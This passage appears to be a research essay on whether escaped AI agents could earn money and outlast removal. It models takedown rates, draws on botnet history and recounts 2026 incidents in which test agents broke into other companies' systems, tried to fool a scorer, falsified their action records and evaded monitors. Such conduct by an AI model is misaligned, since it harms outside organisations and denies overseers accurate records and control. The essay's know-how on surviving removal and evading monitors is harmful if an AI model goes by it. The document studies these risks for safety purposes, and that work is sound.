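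Two cases from the summer of 2026 are only anecdotes. In one, an agent on a platform called iLands emailed the philosopher Toby Ord in July that it had earned nothing in its first 12 days. It still had 5,163 units of the platform's currency, so it must have been running on a starting balance. The email's subject line gave 49 days until the money ran out, but the body gave about 31, so the agent's account of its finances deserves little trust.

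In August, someone in Poland gave an agent about $21.50 and told it to pay for itself. It earned $1.11 in a month, while its owner paid for a server that cost an estimated $10 a day. The agent had won two contests, one against 128 entrants, but hardly anyone was buying. The owner counted 15,155 services on a registry where agents sell to each other. Their sales totaled about $32,000 in 30 days, and one gift-card service accounted for 68% of that.

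### Whether better models would close the gap

The best evidence that earnings could rise comes from freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects, including design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. Import AI (2026) reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, about twice the score of the next best model. Newer models have since come out, so the current figure may well be higher.

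Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page values the 240 projects at more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each. If clients paid the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, an attempt would bring in about $15 on average at the October 2025 success rate and $94 at the July 2026 rate. To cover the cost of one server, an agent would have had to attempt about 26 projects a day in October and about 4 a day in July. The 20-server model would have had to attempt about 81 a day in July.

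Supporting itself would be harder for an escaped agent than the seemingly achievable figure of four projects a day suggests. Agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper projects, and clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who failed five times out of six. Agents tested for the index also receive their projects, whereas a real freelancer has to find clients. Fable 5 is a closed model, so an agent would have to take its weights before running it independently.

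Setting up a business is itself a long task. Suppose it takes 160 hours of skilled work, and an agent succeeds at half of all 20-hour tasks. If its risk of failure is the same in every hour, its chance of finishing the 160 hours is

0.5^(160/20) ≈ 0.4%

The chance of success could be around 5% if agents become less likely to fail once they are well into a task, an assumption that may fit METR's data about as well. Ten independent attempts would then have about a 40% chance of at least one success. So even unreliable agents might eventually start a business if enough of them tried and somebody paid for the failures.

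None of these trials measured income from crime. This is a large gap, because even people who expect escaped AIs to stay marginal think the AIs would get most of their income from crime and stolen computing. The trials are fairly good evidence that agents couldn't yet reliably earn a living legally by late 2026, but they are weak evidence about fraud, because an agent can profit from a few victims without having to satisfy customers.

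### How long malicious software outlasts a takedown

No escaped AI has faced a removal campaign, so the closest precedents are botnets and computer worms. Police and technology companies have many years of experience removing both.

| Botnet | Takedown | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Did not return in any significant form |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | New versions appeared within months and after later takedowns, until police arrested its operator in 2017 |
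| Gameover Zeus | June 2014 | Criminals released a new variant after about six weeks |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | Kept operating until its operators shut it down in early 2022 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Returned after about ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | New activity appeared in less than four months |

Five of these six botnets were active again in some form within a year. That rate isn't representative, because botnets that come back get more attention than those that don't. But these cases show that removing most of a network's machines often isn't enough to shut it down for good. Microsoft said it had disabled 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure within days, but TrickBot lasted more than a year after that.

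These botnets came back because people rebuilt them. Kelihos kept returning while its operator was free and stopped after his arrest. An escaped AI would have to do this rebuilding itself, which requires money and planning as well as copying. If agents could do it, police would have nobody to arrest. The FBI took over the servers that controlled another botnet, Coreflood, and used them to send infected computers a command to stop. Agents would have a similar central weakness if they all relied on one company's model, but not if they had their own weights.

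Worms are a closer match in that they spread without an operator. The Morris worm of 1988 disappeared within days, when the internet was small and administrators could coordinate by phone. Conficker began spreading in late 2008. In early 2009, security companies and internet authorities worked together to block the web addresses it used to receive instructions. That largely stopped anyone from using it, but hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it a decade later. If the number fell from roughly 10 million to roughly 500,000 in ten years, it halved about every 2.3 years.

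The Conficker worm lasted mainly because many owners never updated their computers or didn't know they were infected. Malware can also last because its code is public. Mirai's creators released the code for their botnet of cameras and routers in 2016, and other people were still making new versions years after the creators had pleaded guilty. People could likewise keep launching new copies of an open-weight model after earlier ones were removed.

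A capable AI would be harder to hide than the Conficker worm, which needed almost no computing power. It would occupy expensive chips that their owner usually wants to use. A server that rents for $382 a day is unlikely to go unchecked for ten years, the way a neglected office computer might. The record of worms is therefore much better evidence that agents small enough to run on cheap hardware could survive for long than that agents near the level of a skilled professional could.

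### How fast people respond

Time to removal is the total time defenders take to notice the agent, decide what to do, and shut it down. In the first example, growth turned into decline when this total fell from 11 days to 9. Defenders could lose those two days just waiting for a foreign hosting company to reply.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, tested the first two delays in tabletop exercises in April and June 2025. Participants talked through an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the exercises showed that existing monitoring and response lag "well behind" the abilities of current and near-future models.

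This is a reason to expect a slow first response, but it is a general judgement that doesn't give a number of days to use in the survival condition. A discussion also can't show how long a shutdown would take in practice. Because the scenario took place inside an AI company, it bears more directly on Cotra's position than on Wijk's.

Palisade cites a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, and Hugging Face's timeline of the July 2026 attack spans about four and a half days. Both figures come from real incidents but concern different problems, and neither includes the time needed to find copies that have moved elsewhere. Response times should also change as hosting companies gain experience. They would have no procedure for dealing with the first escaped agent, but by the twentieth they might suspend such agents' accounts automatically.

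### Replicators that nobody hunts

Harmless agents may survive longer than destructive ones because people are less likely to bother removing them. The last infections of the Conficker worm fit this pattern, since people mostly stopped caring about them once they did little damage.

If both effects hold, the population would settle at the size where it becomes annoying enough to hunt. Suppose each copy makes another at a rate of 0.1 per day, and the removal rate is

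λ_takedown = 0.02 + 0.0001 × N

where N is the number of copies. The two rates are equal at 800 copies. A smaller population grows and a larger one shrinks. If people become twice as quick to react to each extra copy, the level falls to 400, but the agents don't die out. For that, the first number, which is the removal rate when nobody is hunting, has to rise above 0.1.

That background rate depends more on ordinary business than on the police. A hosting company will close an unpaid account whether or not its owner is human. Owners reinstall the software on hijacked computers for their own reasons, and criminals compete for the same machines. Mirai, for example, removed rival malicious software from the devices it infected. Being harmless therefore protects an agent from investigators but not from running out of money, and an agent that steals computing to avoid paying harms the computer's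 owner. Agents with very low costs are the most likely to last.

If such an agent lasted for a year, that would be little evidence that a dangerous one could. But an agent that switches to each new open-weight model may become dangerous, and by then it might have many copies. Removing it early would be easier, but hardly anyone would see a reason to do so then.

### What to measure

Three measurements would separate these possibilities.

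| Measurement | How to count it | Favours persistence | Favours marginality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days survived | From the start of a serious search until the last known copy is gone | The group lasts for many months | The group disappears within weeks |
| Net income | Payments from outsiders, minus hardware, tokens, fees and human help at normal wages. Starting money and gifts don't count. | Income covers costs for at least six months | Income stays below costs, so the agent stops when its savings run out |
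| Time to removal | From a copy's first activity to its shutdown, with separate figures for noticing, deciding and acting | The time grows as agents adapt | The time falls after the first few cases |

The number of days survived can mislead without the other two measures. If the San Francisco shop kept losing about $270 a day, its remaining $60,000 would last roughly another 220 days. It would have survived for a year without covering its costs. An agent with a large stolen sum could do the same, so the income has to continue after the first windfall.

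Net income is the easiest of the three to measure now, because nobody has to release an agent or track one down. According to Slashdot, Andon Labs announced a platform in September 2026 that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, though so far it has only a waiting list. If those businesses publish full accounts, including the hours of human help, researchers will have more to judge agents by than a few vending machines, a shop and a café. A digital business that covered its model and hardware costs for six months, while several better models were released, would be the first strong evidence against Ngo's view of the economics. It would not be evidence about time to removal, because nobody would be trying to shut it down.

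Cotra's position depends on time to removal alone, since a hidden group inside a company has no bills to pay.

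## What the 2026 breakouts showed

In early 2026 METR studied whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start and sustain a rogue internal deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models internally. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the report is a good record of what well-informed outsiders expected beforehand.

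METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions:

- Agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.
- More robust deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, because capabilities were advancing so fast.

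The motive was mundane, since agents usually have a limited computing budget and training rewards them for seeming to finish their tasks, which makes extra computing useful. 80,000 Hours describes an agent whose assigned account had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead of the one in its instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

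The agents' main handicap was poor judgement. They were strong at work where progress is easy to check, but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, the researcher METR placed inside Anthropic, collected 16 attack strategies that would work against the company's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

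Rein fooled or disabled the monitors with modest effort. But METR points out that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes, roughly as they read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

The second conclusion applies only once a company is actively investigating, so it doesn't rule out agents doing a lot before then.

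### How the July attack developed

The attack had a two-month history, which OpenAI set out in a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages | |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at around this time |
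| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to the store | An alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the store crash | Staff found the intrusion, took the store offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
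| 19–21 July | Agents gained wide access to part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack a day later, and it told the public on 21 July |

In the first notes, agents asked for help with tasks they couldn't complete. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

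The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%.

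The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within about four hours of the board's first message, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. They didn't just submit the answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they spent most of the next few days trying to fool the scorer or tamper with it. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

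But OpenAI had never set up such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Hundreds of agents had organised themselves around a false belief they took from a published paper.

The agents were well organised. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When agents had little budget left, others recruited them for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would help the rest of the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, and these falsifications all appeared to be small tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

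At Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data wasn't affected.

### How long it took to stop them

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It had not discovered the attack by monitoring the agents. The alert on 19 July was about activity on OpenAI's own systems. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

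The most damaging delay was in deciding what to do. In June an alert came one day after agents gained administrator access, and staff correctly traced the activity to the hacking test but let it continue. In early July staff found and removed the agents' access, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

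OpenAI moved much faster once it treated the problem as urgent. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the main model's family. Another version turned up on 29 July, which suggests that even a company that controls its own hardware can take ten days to find everything. As METR had concluded in May, the agents couldn't withstand a high-priority effort to stop them.

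These dates also allow a rough check on Rein's estimate that a company would catch rogue agents within days or, at most, weeks. The agents' administrator access lasted nine days, from 26 June to 5 July, and the second message board lasted 12, from 8 to 20 July. If the chance of removal was constant, two removals in 21 days imply a weekly chance of about

1 − e^(−7 × 2/21) ≈ 49%

That is close to Rein's estimate, which corresponds to roughly 50%, but two cases are also consistent with anything from about 8% to 84%. The result also depends on the start date chosen. Agents had been finding one another's notes since 13 May, and counting all 53 days from then until 5 July lowers the weekly chance to about 19%.

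A group that tried to hide from people might last longer. But it might also be monitored more closely, since OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

### Breakouts at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue*. One of the incidents had gone undetected. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports that Meta has had similar incidents. Ortutay reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which agents used a public wiki as a message board.

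These cases make it hard to blame the July attack on one company's bad luck. But they aren't fully independent evidence, because the companies train and test their models in similar ways. The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look, so a cluster of disclosures in one summer doesn't show that breakouts became more common.

### What Cotra had wrong

Cotra had co-led METR's work on the Frontier Risk Report, so few outsiders were better placed to guess what had happened in July. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she was very wrong about when the investigation began.

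- **Scale.** She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She didn't expect 1,200 separate agents to have found one another.
- **Messages.** She had read that agents left "notes" for each other, but thought this might be a garbled description of something routine. The investigators found several message boards and at least two places on the open internet where agents communicated.
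- **Aims.** She thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. They could already produce the answers and wanted to know how to get away with using them.
- **Altruism.** Agents often helped their "peers" even when it did nothing for their own task, and some gave up their own chance of success.
- **Concealment.** She hadn't previously seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour. These agents put great effort into altering the records of their actions.

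Cotra held these beliefs after OpenAI's first announcement, when she already knew that agents had broken out and entered another company's servers. She still underestimated how many had done it and how closely they had cooperated, which is stronger evidence of surprise than if she had only failed to predict the attack.

Most of her errors were about how the agents worked together. The message boards, the teams and the sacrifices are relevant to her own position. A group hidden inside a company would need its members to keep cooperating, and in July agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. We learn much less from the attack about the dispute between Wijk and Ngo.

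### Who had predicted it

In a forum discussion after the attack, Segerie wrote that he had barely reacted because such events were so easy to predict in general terms. Another participant disagreed and asked to see his advance prediction. This participant knew of only one advance prediction, by Seth Herd, who had written about "a country of alien idiots in a datacenter", a play on Amodei's "country of geniuses".

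Segerie conceded that he had not registered a forecast and that Herd deserved credit. But he pointed to two precedents. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown it could get out of a test environment, although people had told it to try. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other model METR had measured. Segerie thought it was only a matter of time before one model had both the ability and the inclination, though he admitted this was easy to say in retrospect.

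Herd's phrase fits the July agents remarkably well, since they did expert work in pursuit of a mistaken idea. But nobody in the exchange quoted a date, a probability or a definition of the event from Herd's post, so what they quoted can't be checked as a forecast. Herd deserves credit for foreseeing the kind of trouble to expect, though a forecast of its timing or size would have been more valuable.

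Segerie's precedents gave good reason to expect that some agent would break out of some test, but they provide little evidence about whether hundreds of agents would form teams. Suppose, for illustration, that someone reading those reports in June had given a breakout by the end of the year an 80% chance, and large-scale cooperation a 5% chance if a breakout happened. The July attack involved both, so that reader would have given it a 4% chance. Segerie could therefore find the breakout unsurprising and Cotra could find the whole attack astonishing without contradicting each other.

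METR's May report did fairly well by this standard. It identified the agents' habit of cheating on hard tasks and their poor judgement, both of which were central to what happened in July. But its main conclusions don't mention separate agents finding one another.

The other participant suggested that Segerie predict the next public embarrassments. Segerie replied that he would make a proper list when he had time, but that for now his time was better spent emailing journalists and policymakers about this one. He may be right, but without such a list people could have the same argument after the next incident.

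### Was it just poor security?

Many experts think the attack reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay. He called the security of the test environments "extremely lax" and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence.

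Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She also said that talk of autonomous models conveniently spares OpenAI the blame while making its products seem powerful. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London described the breakout as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers didn't want, and noted that researchers have documented this for years. Researchers cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

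OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. Staff noticed unauthorised internet access in May, traced an alert to the agents in June and found a serious intrusion in early July, yet testing resumed two days later. OpenAI had also trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which fits Misra's explanation of why the agents communicated. An outsider reading only that timeline could reasonably conclude that a more cautious company would have stopped the agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

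But lax security is only part of the explanation. The agents got out partly by exploiting flaws that the software's developer hadn't known about, so keeping the software up to date wouldn't have been enough to contain them, though cutting the connection to the outside world entirely might have been. Some of the early judgements also came before outsiders knew the scale of the breakouts. Gkoutzis, for instance, was reacting in July to what sounded like one model breaking out.

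Poor security also explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical joined it, or why some sacrificed their own tasks for others. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

If lax security was the main cause of the breakouts, they should become rare at companies that isolate their tests properly, even as models improve. If the agents' persistence and cooperation matter more, agents should keep escaping well-built environments or start causing trouble inside them. If more capable models ran for a year in a properly isolated environment without a breakout, that would be good evidence for Misra and Khlaaf's explanation.

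Even if they are right, that isn't very reassuring about the first claim, that an AI can get out. An AI only has to escape the environments companies actually build, and most companies that will run capable agents have less money and expertise than OpenAI.

People also disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted in Scientific American, answered "No" when asked whether the agent had really run amok. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thinks "rogue" is fair in some sense. In AIhub (2026), he compares the agents to a program that damages your files before you can stop it, and adds that some old computer viruses probably still survive on the internet. The comparison to a damaging program is apt, but the July agents never demonstrated that they could survive as those viruses probably have.

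How people describe the agents could affect what the public learns. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They worry that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour will neglect managers' decisions. Those decisions also matter for the escape dispute, because they determined how long the agents kept going. The inquiries might also obtain internal records, which would help test Cotra's position.

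### What the attack tested

The July attack thoroughly tested the first in the chain of claims about whether AI could escape and survive, but only partly tested the rest.

| Claim | What happened in July | How much it should change people's views |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out | Agents left their test environment more than once | A lot, for anyone who doubted it |
| Obtaining weights | Nobody has reported that agents copied any | Very little |
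| Finding hardware | Agents ran code on other companies' machines, but their models stayed at OpenAI | A little |
| Paying for it | OpenAI paid for the agents' computing | Not at all |
| Avoiding removal | Agents returned after one clean-up and failed to withstand the next | Somewhat for footholds inside a company, little for escaped AIs |
| Mattering | The agents disrupted two companies, and OpenAI then shut the main model down | Very little |

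OpenAI's account of the attack and its response doesn't mention stolen weights or a model running on anyone else's hardware. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover the extent of the security breach, so they can't confirm whether either happened. As of May, OpenAI required two people to approve any access to weights, according to 80,000 Hours. It is unknown whether that rule would have stopped the agents, because they were trying to get a passing mark and had little reason to test it.

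The hardware claim is less clear-cut. The agents ran tools and relayed data using Hugging Face's servers and a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. This shows agents can find and use computers that nobody gave them, but running a leading model takes much more powerful machines. Thickstun told Ortutay that the idea of such models spreading was "completely unrealistic" because they need massive data centres.

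That is true of serving millions of customers, but one copy may need only a couple of servers. Thickstun also said his fears would feel more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Palisade's results from May had already provided some of that evidence. His better argument is that few computers can host a leading model, and the July attack didn't test this.

The agents also did not have to earn anything. METR tested the ability to earn money more directly by giving Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much as it could. 80,000 Hours reports that the model made nothing in any of its four runs.

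The evidence on whether agents can survive removal is mixed. The agents rebuilt their message board within about a day of testing resuming, which fits the prediction that agents would return after a clean-up. But they could do so only because OpenAI started new agents on the same kind of test, whereas agents being hunted outside a company would have to start themselves.

The attack also slightly weakens Wijk's argument about separate cells, which depends on the cells hiding in different ways. In July, hundreds of agents accepted the same false belief about the scorer, and over 90% of those already established on the board quickly joined the attack. This is the best evidence so far that many copies can make the same mistake together, though agents that shared a message board may have been more alike than isolated cells would be.

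Cotra's position gained the most support. As an invented example, suppose someone had given her early steps a 20% chance of being realistic, and thought large-scale unauthorised cooperation by mid-2026 had a 40% chance of happening if they were and a 10% chance if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing that cooperation would raise their estimate to 50%. Someone who blames OpenAI's training for the cooperation would choose a ratio closer to 1, which would raise the estimate less.

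One detail in OpenAI's report is relevant to her third step, in which a group of agents influences how later models are trained. The unreleased model behind most of the attack was being trained during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. It may have learned then that looking for other agents helps. If so, misbehaviour by one set of agents shaped a later version of the model without anyone, human or AI, intending it. The timing alone doesn't prove this, but OpenAI could test it because it has kept versions of the model in restricted storage. It could give versions from before and after mid-May an impossible task in a sealed environment and compare how often they look for other agents.

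## Why a test result may not settle the dispute

Suppose OpenAI ran that comparison and neither version of the model looked for other agents. The model might have learned nothing from its weeks of contact in May. Or the agents might have lacked the time to find one another, or recognised the task as a test and behaved better than usual. People who disagreed before the test could each choose the explanation that supported their view.

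### When a model fails because of its testers

A model's score depends partly on how much effort testers put into drawing out what it can do (elicitation), for example by giving it good tools and instructions. The laboratory worm would probably have copied itself to far fewer machines if the researchers hadn't written special tools for it.

Even the wording of a question can affect a test's result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them records of both and asking questions about them. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another, so the researchers chose questions separately for each model. Adding questions improved the scores, up to about five to seven questions.

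The same approach would work for replication and survival. Testers could publish how much the agent's results improved with each extra week of work on its tools. If the results were still improving when the money ran out, a failure would mean little. It would also help if the people who expect the agent to succeed prepared it themselves. If Wijk's side had six months to build an agent and defenders still removed every copy within days, they could hardly blame the failure on a half-hearted attempt.

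Outside evaluators rarely get that long. METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, but ten days would also be a short time to build a good replicating agent.

### When a model recognises the test

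Li and colleagues scored 12 models on how well they tell tests from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed findings from 2025 and 2026. One team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that this can happen. Another found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But models may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it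 studied distinguished tests from real use in their internal workings. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator didn't trust its own results.

Such results can be hard to interpret. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or had detected that they were being tested.

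Believing a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do elsewhere, so these cases are weaker evidence about Claude's inclinations than they first appear.

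A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below about 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of those runs as tests and would have behaved well in them regardless, only the other 100 are informative, and its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 3%. Testers should therefore estimate how often a model recognises each test, and report the runs it didn't recognise separately. They can also build tests from records of real work. Researchers with access to one model's internals have made it behave during a test as it did with real users, but outsiders rarely have that access.

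The possibility that an agent recognises a test affects Cotra's position more than the argument between Wijk and Ngo. Her position depends on what agents would do when they think nobody is checking. In a survival trial, the testers tell the agent to survive, so recognising the test gives it no obvious reason to hold back, unless it wants to hide its abilities.

### When the setting is too easy

Palisade's agents succeeded against deliberately easy targets, so their results are evidence only about similarly easy targets. METR's time horizons call for the same caution. METR rated its tasks by how "messy" they were, meaning how much they shared the features of real work that tidy tests leave out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models tested then succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do much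 better. But a 20-hour horizon on mostly tidy tasks may still correspond to a much shorter one on messy tasks, especially tasks as messy as evading people who keep changing their methods.

Researchers can fix this by taking away the agent's help one piece at a time. In the first round, they might tell the agent which machine to use. In later rounds, it would have to find one itself, then find one on a monitored network, and finally find one while a team hunted it. Both sides would predict the success rate for each round. If the rate fell from 70% to 5% when monitoring began, they would know which obstacle mattered. They couldn't learn this from a single overall score.

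Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

### What investigators could not see

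The outside investigation of the July attack is probably the best public evidence about how agents behave in a real breakout, but it was severely limited. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. Nearly all the records they read came from a single week, and the agents had falsified some of them.

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to have two days. They first worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a set covering nearly all the agents that had used the message board until their third visit, and they expanded and revised their report considerably as they learned more. They never got to question the main model.

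The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. One forum commenter objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were conspiring.

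The evidence of cooperation is still strong because the investigators could read the agents' messages. But the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. Cotra's third step, in which one group of agents influences the next model, depends on the answers to those questions.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report drew on even less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called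 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly weakens the verdict, because a "low risk" result is only slightly reassuring if the method would probably produce it even when the risk was high. The agreement is also short-lived, because it depends on limits that each new model may remove. Cotra could accept the whole review without changing her forecast.

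METR then got much more access so it could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

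In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Publishing the evidence is a better remedy for the escape dispute than access alone, because neither side has to trust the evaluator's judgement. But it doesn't help when the most useful evidence is also commercially sensitive.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can do the job at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The objection about authority matters more for enforcing promises than for settling a factual dispute, but the one about closeness is relevant to the evidence. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced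 some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### How much silence weighs

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth in a set of records it had overlooked. That break-in dated from January, so for seven months the lack of a finding had been very weak evidence that it hadn't happened.

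The weight of silence depends on the chance d that people would have noticed something if it existed. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − d) ÷ 1 = 1 − d

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a quiet escaped AI is already running somewhere, and then hears that nobody has found one.

| Chance of noticing it | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
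|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% |

A harmless agent that pays its bills probably belongs near the top of this table, and a large population of agents near the bottom. The same absence of reports can therefore be strong evidence against the growth that METR considered possible but almost no evidence against Wijk's few hidden survivors.

METR counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources on what agents can do. Using such absences is reasonable for abilities that many people would try to use and then talk about. For example, if agents could easily earn enough to cover their running costs, thousands of people would be letting them do it, and some would publish the results.

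For hidden agents, the remedy is to measure d, the share of them that searchers find. A security agency could place 50 harmless decoy agents on machines whose owners had agreed to this, without telling the searchers. If the searchers found five, d would be around 10%.

Anthropic's later search of about 481 million records found the four known break-ins again and no others as severe. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding each break-in, it would have found all four about 6% of the time, so the true chance is probably higher. But the researchers already knew about those four when they designed the search. It also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misconduct that left none.

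### From weaker systems to stronger ones

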